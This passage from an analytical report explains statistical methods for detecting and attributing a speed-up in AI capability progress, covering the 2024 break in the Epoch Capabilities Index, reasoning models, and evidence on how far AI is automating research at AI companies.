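3. Assign a share H of each result to a run length of zero, and the rest to a run that is one score longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The method has no built-in alarm rule. An analyst might raise an alarm when the probability that the current run began within the last four quarters reaches 90 percent. The probability of a run length of zero cannot signal a change, because it always equals H when the hazard is constant. The analyst can detect a change only as later scores shift probability towards short runs.

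The hazard, H, has the same role as the 10 percent in the base-rate calculation. Suppose that each of the last three scores is four times as likely under a new trend as under the old one, and consider only a change just before those scores. If the analyst expects one change in ten years of quarterly data, H is 1/40 and the probability of a change is 62 percent. If they expect one every two years, H is 1/8 and the probability is 90 percent. A prior that looks harmless can decide whether the alarm goes off, but the method makes the analyst state it openly.

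The main danger is a poor model of the data. Adams and MacKay assume that scores within a run are independent draws from one distribution. A steadily rising index breaks this assumption, and the method could report repeated changes as the scores climb. The analyst can use quarterly gains instead, or fit a trend within each run, but correlated errors can still look like changes. The basic method also assumes that a new run's parameters are independent of the old run's, so after every change it has to estimate the slope again from very few scores.

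Their own demonstrations use much longer series. One has 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, and another covers British coal-mining explosions week by week from 1851 to 1962. The explosion series resembles a progress series because the accident rate is the slope of the cumulative count. A frontier series for AI may have a few dozen records.

### Watching many series

An analyst may follow many benchmarks, software vulnerability counts and paper counts at once. Testing twenty independent series at the 5 percent level each gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If a report charts only the one series that accelerated, readers cannot tell that the analyst also tested nineteen that did not.

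As with a search over dates, the simplest correction is to divide the false alarm rate by the number of tests. With twenty series, an overall rate of 5 percent becomes 0.25 percent for each. In the example, six quarters after the break, this raises the threshold for the t-value from 2.2 to about 4.0 and lowers the chance of detecting the change from about 95 percent to a little over half. The correction is too strict when series move together, as AI benchmarks do. However, agreement among such series is also weaker evidence, because one unusually good model, or one change in how laboratories run tests, can bend many of them in the same quarter.

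It is often better to choose one main series beforehand and use the others to check an alarm. Alternatively, the analyst can test the average of several series, which reduces the noise specific to each. But averaging can hide an acceleration in a single field, and automation may well affect some fields long before others.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Even an analyst with one series can run many tests without noticing. They can try two scales, include or exclude minor models, start the baseline in different years, and stop when a bend appears. Each choice may be defensible, but the stated false alarm rate holds only if the data didn't influence any of these choices.

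*Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the oil shock of 1974 as an example of a break date chosen after seeing the data. Economists "know" that the shock went with a slowdown in output because they had already seen output slow down afterwards. A conventional test on the same data therefore cannot show whether the shock had an effect. Only later scores or a different series can test an idea formed this way.

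Writing down the rule before the data arrive, known as pre-registration, prevents much of this. The plan should name the series and its version, the scale, the models that count, the training period and the dates of the checks. It should give the smallest slope ratio that matters, the alarm threshold, and the false alarm rate over the whole monitoring period rather than for each check. It also needs a rule for what to do if the compilers change the index.

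The analyst can then run the complete procedure on a few thousand artificial series that have no change in slope and whose noise matches the real series in size and correlation, and count the false alarms. Repeating this with slopes that increase by factors of 1.3, 1.5 and 2 gives the power and the typical delay. It is much better to do this before the first real alarm, because the simulations may show that the procedure has a 40 percent false alarm rate or takes four years to detect a slope ratio of 1.3.

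## The 2024 speed-up in AI capability scores

The best-studied change of slope in AI progress dates from 2024 and was found in retrospect. Ho and colleagues' early-warning procedure, run on real benchmark results, placed a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just below their alarm threshold of 2, so the procedure would not have raised an alarm even with more than a year of scores after the break. A ratio slightly above 2 would also have been weak evidence of an acceleration, because the procedure gives a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations without one.

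### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI then looked for a break in the ECI itself, using scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a record. It fitted two joined lines to these records, choosing the break date by a grid search over 5,000 candidates. To estimate margins of error, it used a bootstrap, drawing random samples of models and repeating the whole fit on each.

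| | Best estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The kinked line has a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a straight line. Epoch AI converts this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise the probability of a break from 50 percent to about 85 percent for someone who started at even odds. The kinked line also had the lower BIC in about 80 percent of the random samples.

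The evidence for a change of slope is good, though not overwhelming. Epoch AI's fit statistics imply a t-value of about 3.2 for the change if the errors are independent. This is well above 2.1, the threshold when the date is fixed in advance, but slightly below 3.4, the cautious threshold for a search over dates in the earlier example of 16 scores.

The slope before the break is the weakest part of the result, so the pace since 2024 is much better established than the factor by which it increased. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 126.6. The early slope of 8 points a year therefore depends heavily on four records set between December 2021 and March 2022, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the early models does not substantially change its conclusions, but removing those four records, with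 the break kept at the same date, changes the ratio to 6, with slopes of about 2.7 and 16.2 points a year.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon also suggests a speed-up. As Ho and colleagues note, METR had already found in 2025 that the doubling time might have dropped from 7 months to 4 during 2024, a ratio of 1.75. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting years, all with its newer task suite:

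| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 89 days |

METR calculated all three before its March 2026 correction, which does not remove the speed-up. Even if the correction reduced the last horizon in the series from 2024 by the maximum of 20 percent and left the first unchanged, the doubling time would rise only from 89 days to about 93.

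The three periods overlap, so dividing 196 by 89 does not give a slope ratio. The line from 2019 already includes the fast recent models. The line from 2024 starts after a pause, which makes it steeper than a line that includes the pause. On the newer suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon as the March 2023 version.

Epoch AI applied its own method to METR's data and found an acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024, which is smaller and later than the break in the ECI. The horizons that Epoch AI lists support this figure. The doubling time is 6.3 months for the four records up to November 2023 and 4.6 months for the eleven from June 2024 onwards, a ratio of about 1.4. But these horizons come from METR's old suite. The newer suite has a steeper line and would probably give a larger ratio.

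### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a kink may fit the data better than a straight line only because no other alternative was tested. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure it built from several sets of mathematics problems, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

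| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One constant slope |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and a separate line for all others |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented linear | A slope that rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | A slope that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A slope that rises as a power of time |
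| Exponential | A slope that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | A score that heads for infinity at a finite date |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to a cutoff and tested how well it predicted later ones, moving the cutoff forward one observation at a time. For the ECI, the first cutoff was in June 2024. Epoch AI selected the curve with the smallest typical error over the six months after each cutoff. It had chosen this horizon beforehand, as long enough to test a real forecast but short enough for the limited span of the data.

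Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking depended on a few models. For each series, it removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, rather than following a single straight line from 2023. Across the three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best. In these fits, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On any one measure, however, several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the study does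 not settle the current growth rate.

Hiding the later scores does not remove hindsight from the test, because Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. The good predictions show that the split describes the data well, but a forecaster in June 2024 could not have used it to predict the change, because they would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

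The WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not focused recent training on the test's setting, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. But only about one year of the scores predates the reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much, because these two fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. In this training method, developers reward a model for good answers, and a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming automatically.

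### Two lines or one kink

Unlike a kink, the reasoning split allows a jump as well as a change of slope, and it sorts models by type instead of by date. For several months, developers released models of both types, so no single date can separate them.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the other one, which equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

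A method that forces two lines to meet gives the wrong date for a jump like this. Extended backwards, both lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model was released. The method has to place the change of slope near that crossing, even if nothing happened then. Epoch AI's estimate of 8 April falls between the crossing and that model's release, so it may not be the date of any real event.

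For simplicity, Epoch AI's split counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. Only two reasoning models had set records by then, so most of the evidence for the faster line comes from a period in which every model is counted as a reasoning model. The split therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time.

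### Testing the explanation

The main objection to crediting reasoning models with the speed-up is that it seems to have started before they were released. The fitted break is five months before the release of o1-preview, and even the 90 percent interval for the break's date ends in August 2024, before that release.

Fixing the break at 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, removes much of this objection. The same 17 records then give slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 points a year, again a ratio of 1.85. The squared errors are 15 percent larger than with the April date, but the model has one parameter fewer because the date is fixed. Its BIC is 46.5, slightly better than the 47.0 of the April fit. The scores are therefore compatible with a break in September, but this is not a fair comparison of the two dates, because the September date was chosen with knowledge of the release.

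A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that models without step-by-step reasoning also improved faster in 2024. In Epoch AI's September data, the highest score among these models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4. It then rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had added 3.5 of those points by June, before any reasoning model was available. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this acceleration.

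GPT-4 may have been an unusually strong model that the rest of the field took a year to match. The steep year would then be partly a return to normal progress. The 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score, 121 to 130, is wide enough to allow this. Alternatively, the important change may have begun before models started to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI points out that three related changes happened within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning after the main training run, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more computing power while answering. The additional reinforcement learning could also have improved models that don't write out their reasoning.

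Figures from OpenAI support the view that the gains came from this later stage of training. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. However, OpenAI changed how it splits text into units during this period, which may affect the comparison, and it acknowledges that the sample of unseen text is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi thinks this unlikely.

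Overall, the evidence favours a change in training methods during 2024 as the explanation for the speed-up. Reasoning models were the most visible result of that change. The evidence is too weak to show which of the related changes mattered most.

### The part that AI played in the research

Few people attribute this speed-up to AI doing research, mainly because of the timing. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. He doubts that these tools sped up anyone at an AI laboratory before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. He bases this on anecdotes, but Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that no study had conclusively shown any uplift by February 2025.

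The speed-up was also so large that AI tools are very unlikely to have caused most of it, though they may have helped a little in 2024. To make progress 1.85 times as fast, AI would have had to multiply researchers' productivity by about 4.5 on Redwood Research's central formula, and by about 26 on the elasticity implied by Anthropic's statement. Anthropic's staff reported a figure of 4x only in 2026, for a far stronger model.

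A new training method nearly doubled the pace of progress on these measures, a much larger effect than the 20 or 30 percent that automation might have added by early 2026. Another such method could easily be mistaken for automation, and a slowdown as the gains from the current one run out could hide automation's effect. Popst thinks the present pace may be temporary, because laboratories are rapidly expanding methods that started from a very low base and are expensive to scale.

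### The slope through 2026

The ECI has so far shown neither such a slowdown nor a clear second acceleration. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful check because Epoch AI calculated the ECI trend from data downloaded two days before the model came out. The trend gives a score of 165.3 for early September 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 162 to 171 for the next record. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166.

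The simplest comparison is between progress before and after GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150. The record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

Fitting lines to all the records gives a less tidy answer and shows how much the newest scores matter:

| Records | Slope | Ratio to the first line |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (six models) | 14.0 points a year | |
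| GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 (seven models) | 18.4 points a year | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra (nine models) | 15.8 points a year | 1.1 |

An analyst whose data ended in June 2026 would have found an acceleration of 30 percent, about what some estimates of uplift predicted. Adding the next two records, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, reduces the acceleration by more than half. The remaining difference in slope, 1.8 points a year, is slightly smaller than its standard error.

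That does not rule out a contribution from automation. With this much scatter, and assuming independent errors, the slope ratio would have to be about 1.4 for a test on these 15 records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change. A ratio of 1.2 or 1.3 could go unnoticed.

Changes to the index add uncertainty. Lee puts Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, put it at 166, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress. Epoch AI has also moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified margins of error.

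The overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Astra would therefore not be a record in a frontier series for software engineering alone.

Other sources do not settle whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR's suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by the spring. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, but that index uses its own scale, so its scores cannot extend the ECI. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But thezvi takes OpenAI's perplexity figures as further evidence of acceleration,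 because base models have been improving again since GPT-5.3. If he is right, the gains should eventually lift the ECI above its trend, but Astra's score was less than a point above that trend.

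## Separating automation from money, compute, staff and measurement

Epoch AI explains the 2024 break using facts from outside the capability scores, such as when the first reasoning models came out and how developers trained them. An analyst who suspects automation also needs outside evidence showing, for each possible cause, when the effect would have started, how widely it would have spread, and which research inputs would have changed.

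### The rival causes

Automation has at least six rivals, and each predicts something different:

- Automation should bend the curve gradually, at least one model generation after researchers start using the tools. The effect should be largest where they use AI most, and output should grow faster than staff and compute would explain.
- More money or staff should show in budgets and payrolls well before the bend. Progress should speed up wherever the new people work, while output per person stays on its old path.
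- More compute should show in chip deliveries and in the size of training runs. Larger models should do better on most kinds of task, including those that nobody trained them for.
- A new method or instrument should take effect quickly, first at one laboratory and then at those that copy it. It may favour certain tasks, as reasoning models favoured mathematics and programming, and it can work without any change in inputs.
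- A shift of attention should speed up one field and slow down another that loses people or compute to it.
- A change in measurement should act on the date of the revision, on every developer at once, and only in the series that changed.
- An unusual baseline requires no new cause at all. If the early slope was low by chance, a return to the normal rate looks like an acceleration.

These causes can act together, and one can produce another. Useful AI products bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which speed up research. An analyst testing whether machines are doing the research should exclude speedups that arise this way, even though AI contributes to them.

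Measurement is usually the easiest cause to check, because anyone with the old test results can recalculate the series. Changes in method and inputs come next. Any change in slope that these causes don't explain may be due to automation or to a cause that nobody has listed, so the analyst still needs positive evidence that AI did the work.

### Dividing progress by effort

When a field doubles its staff and then progresses faster, an obvious correction is to divide the progress by the effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) do this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economic study of research in several industries:

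research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. Its best-known case is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which grew by about 35 percent a year for decades. Sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18 while the progress curve stayed straight on a log scale.

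Since research productivity normally falls, automation may show only as a slower fall. Suppose an index has risen at a constant rate while effort has grown 40 percent a year, so productivity has fallen 29 percent a year (1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71). The next year, the slope rises by 30 percent, but effort doubles. Productivity falls 35 percent (1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65), faster than before, so the extra effort is more than enough to explain the steeper slope.

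The weak point is measuring effort. Spending overstates it when companies bid up the pay of the same few researchers, unless the wage in the formula covers those researchers. A single company's spending understates it, because the company also uses ideas that others have published. Effort also takes time to produce progress, so the ratio of progress to effort depends on whether the analyst compares this year's progress with this year's staff or last year's.

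AI agents create a further problem because the compute they run on appears in the research budget. If the analyst counts that compute as effort, a successful switch from people to agents may leave measured productivity unchanged. Effort should therefore exclude the agents' compute, which requires the breakdown of compute use that Chan and colleagues want companies to record. Another of their measures is the share of research spending that goes to compute. A rise in that share could signal automation, but buying chips for larger experiments would also raise it.

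A falling headcount is not a reliable sign of automation either. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive and people still have to do the remaining work. A company in that position may hire faster than before. Funding cycles and changes of strategy also affect headcount.

### How slower compute growth could hide automation

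Dividing by effort treats all inputs alike. A model that gives compute and labour separate roles shows how a slowdown in one could cancel a gain in the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. Companies improve algorithms by spending compute on experiments, though ideas may become harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithmic quality grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's.

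The main version of the model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI. An appendix adds human researchers. With the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, its equation simplifies to roughly:

horizon growth = 0.60 × compute growth + 0.29 × labour growth

Each growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff grows 1.6-fold, the rate cited for OpenAI, the time horizon doubles every 8.6 months. Slowing compute growth to threefold a year lengthens the doubling time to 10.5 months.

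Whitfill and colleagues do not treat AI assistance as additional research staff. If it does act that way, uplift growing 1.8-fold a year would exactly cancel the slowdown, and the horizon would keep doubling every 8.6 months.

This could become a practical problem later in the decade. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In their main model, this slowdown means AI reaches a one-month time horizon, at 50 percent success, in 2033 instead of 2029.

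The evidence for the model is modest. It comes from comparing language models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute at a similar slope in both families, and a single shared slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation. This supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but it does not test the link between experiments and better algorithms. The record from 2018 to 2025 cannot separate the effects of the inputs either, because compute and the horizon grew together at nearly constant rates, so the formula's division of credit between the inputs is an assumption.

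The model also starts from a horizon that doubled steadily every seven months. METR's later figures show a faster rate since 2024. If compute growth was steady through that year, something else must have contributed to the change.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed fields

The second method compares the field under study with a similar field that makes little use of AI. Anything that affects both fields, such as a general rise in funding, should change the slope of both curves. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison field from the change in the field under study.

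Suppose two fields have 100 researchers each, and an AI tool becomes available only to the first. The table gives the slope of each field's progress series in points per year.

| | Exposed field | Comparison field | Estimated effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 8 | |
| After, if the tool works | 15 | 10 | (15 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 3 |
| After, if the tool is useless but 20 researchers change fields | 12 | 6.4 | (12 − 10) − (6.4 − 8) = 3.6 |

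In the second row, the comparison field gained 2 points a year without the tool, so the analyst attributes 3 of the exposed field's 5 points to the tool. The last row assumes that progress is proportional to staff. The tool has no effect in that row, but its estimated effect is larger than that of the working tool because moving researchers between the fields raises one slope and lowers the other. Dividing each slope by the number of researchers removes the false effect, because the ratios stay at 0.10 and 0.08.

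A promising tool is likely to attract people and money to the fields where it works. Developers' focus on mathematics and programming creates a similar problem for anyone who uses WeirdML as the comparison for the 2024 speed-up.

The method assumes that both slopes would have changed equally without the tool, but the result depends on whether the change is measured in points or percent. In the second row, the comparison field sped up by 2 points a year, or 25 percent. Adding 2 points to the exposed field's old slope gives an expected slope of 12, while adding 25 percent gives 12.5, so the tool's estimated effect is 3 points or 2.5. The analyst can test the assumption by repeating the calculation for an earlier date on which nothing happened. A large "effect" at that date means the fields were already diverging.

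If the comparison field also uses AI, the comparison underestimates AI's effect. For example, if AI makes the exposed field 1.5 times as fast and the comparison field 1.2 times as fast, comparing the two gives a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Researchers in many sciences now write code with AI, so a comparison field unaffected by AI is hard to find.

With regular measurements from both fields, an analyst can subtract one series from the other and fit a kinked line to the difference. This is an interrupted time series with a control. A revision that shifts both series equally cancels out, but subtraction can also add noise. When the errors in the two series are equally large, the difference has 1.4 times the scatter of either series if the errors are independent, and less scatter than either series only if their correlation is above 0.5.

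A weighted mixture of fields may be a good match when no single field is. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced this approach, called synthetic control, in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and make the mixture follow the exposed series as closely as possible before the date of interest. For example, fields with slopes of 8 and 13 points a year, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, would match an exposed field with a slope of 10. If those two fields later rise at 9 and 14 points a year, the mixture rises at 11. An exposed field that rises at 15 has gained 4 points a year relative to the mixture.

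To judge whether 4 points is unusual, the analyst treats each comparison field in turn as if it had received the tool and estimates the effect. If the field that did receive the tool shows the largest effect of 20 fields, the probability of that ranking without any real effect is 5 percent. With fewer than 20 fields, the test cannot give a probability as low as 5 percent. The method has a more basic problem with AI capability, which was already advancing faster than every comparison field, so no mixture of those fields can match it.

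Bayesian structural time series models drop the restriction on the weights given to comparison series. Brodersen and colleagues at Google published a widely used version in 2015. It treats the exposed series as the sum of a drifting trend, a weighted combination of comparison series and noise. The analyst fits the model to data from before the tool was introduced, then projects it forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual scores and the projection, with a margin of error. This margin widens with time because the trend may drift, so a bend of 20 or 30 percent in a short series could easily fall within it.

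### Trials with software developers

Randomised trials don't need a comparison field. They measure how much AI helps with individual tasks, and most have tested programming. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

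That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code unusually well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but both margins of error included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. AI probably helped a lot on those tasks, so the trial would have understated the benefit. Recruiting people who will work without AI becomes harder as the tools improve.

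The first trial also shows that surveys can mislead, since the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a new tool and later underrate it once used to it. A task that AI has fully taken over may disappear from the answers, because researchers no longer think of it as part of their job.

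### From activity to finished products

Even an accurate measurement of coding speed can greatly overstate progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The bottleneck formula from earlier gives a 30 percent rise in releases if coding accounts for about 36 percent of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. This only illustrates how the gap could arise, because the 180 percent is the top of a range and more activity is not the same as faster work.

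The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and checking it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. When code takes little effort to write, people also make many extra attempts that never reach a release, and a count of code changes includes them.

Attention can become scarce outside programming too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is work that did not exist before.

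The same study followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is stronger evidence than a rise in the company's average output, because hiring more capable people cannot explain it. But employees may adopt a tool when they have work that suits it, or while they are getting better at their jobs. The study also measured output by the quantity of code, sales and contracts, and only code has much to do with research.

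### Measuring the share of research that AI does

Trials and output counts do not show how much of the research AI carries out. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records of its research and development, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

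By August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. If a new model rated work like its own more generously, the index would rise even if working practices stayed the same.

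The index is also hard to convert into a change in the pace of research. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. That figure ignores the time spent supervising Claude, which would lower it, and AI's speedup of much of the work at AL3, which would raise it. Because the cut-off is fixed, a small improvement in the model could also have moved many tasks up to AL4 at once, if they were just below it in February. The rise from 1 to 26 percent is good evidence that AI's role grew quickly, but it does not mean that AI's contribution to progress grew 26-fold.

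Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, intended for use in combination because each has a different weakness. Several would help to explain a bend:

| Measure | What automation should do to it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | AI alone should catch up with the mixed teams | Human participants differ from one trial to the next |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It should fall faster | Better data and larger training runs can also improve it |
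| Researchers' use of time | Time should shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities also change |
| Spread of performance among researchers | It may widen as some people get more from AI | Companies struggle to measure performance in research |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list should grow | Companies would have to define the actions consistently |

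Algorithms that help more at larger scale distort the second measure. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. A company that only trained larger models could therefore appear to have made a discovery.

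Only AI companies can collect most of these figures. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders' inferences about automation from indirect signals would be far less reliable than internal monitoring. They do not test this judgement.

### An attribution from inside one company

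The most thorough attempt so far to explain a bend, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), combines several of these methods. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

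When AI and other causes multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct percentage of the gain to credit to AI, even if the size of each effect is certain. Suppose that AI made research 1.6 times as fast and other causes made it 1.2 times as fast, for a total of 1.92. Without AI, the pace would drop to 1.2, a loss of 78 percent of the gain. But AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.6, which is 65 percent of the gain.

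Taken at face value, METR's figures mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is more than many people expected. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

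The public ECI shows a much smaller change, with a slope ratio of about 1.1 after GPT-5. Both results can be right, because the public index covers released models from all companies, while METR's estimate covers one company and includes its unreleased models. thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone also fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of slope. Adding the internal models raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, makes the single-step explanation much harder to defend.

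Causes other than automation remain possible. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check. More compute for experiments could also speed up research, even if training compute stayed on its previous trend.

A new training method is the alternative explanation that outsiders would find hardest to rule out. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others to go faster. Outsiders would need that information to tell whether the gains came from AI or from people finding a better method.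 METR's conclusion deserves considerable weight because its researchers saw the evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

### Evidence that separates the causes

| Cause of the bend | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| More money or staff | Payrolls grow before the bend, and progress per researcher stays on its old trend |
| More compute | The companies that gain the most chips speed up the most, however much they use AI in research |
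| New method or instrument | Each laboratory speeds up when it adopts the method, including those that make little use of AI |
| Shift of attention | Another field slows down, and the two together progress about as fast as before |
| Changed measurement | The bend disappears when old and new models take the same tests |
| Unusual baseline | The bend shrinks or disappears when the baseline starts earlier |
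| Automation | Trials show uplift on whole research projects, progress outruns every other input, and teams slow down when they lose access to AI |

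## Safety thresholds that depend on the rate of AI progress

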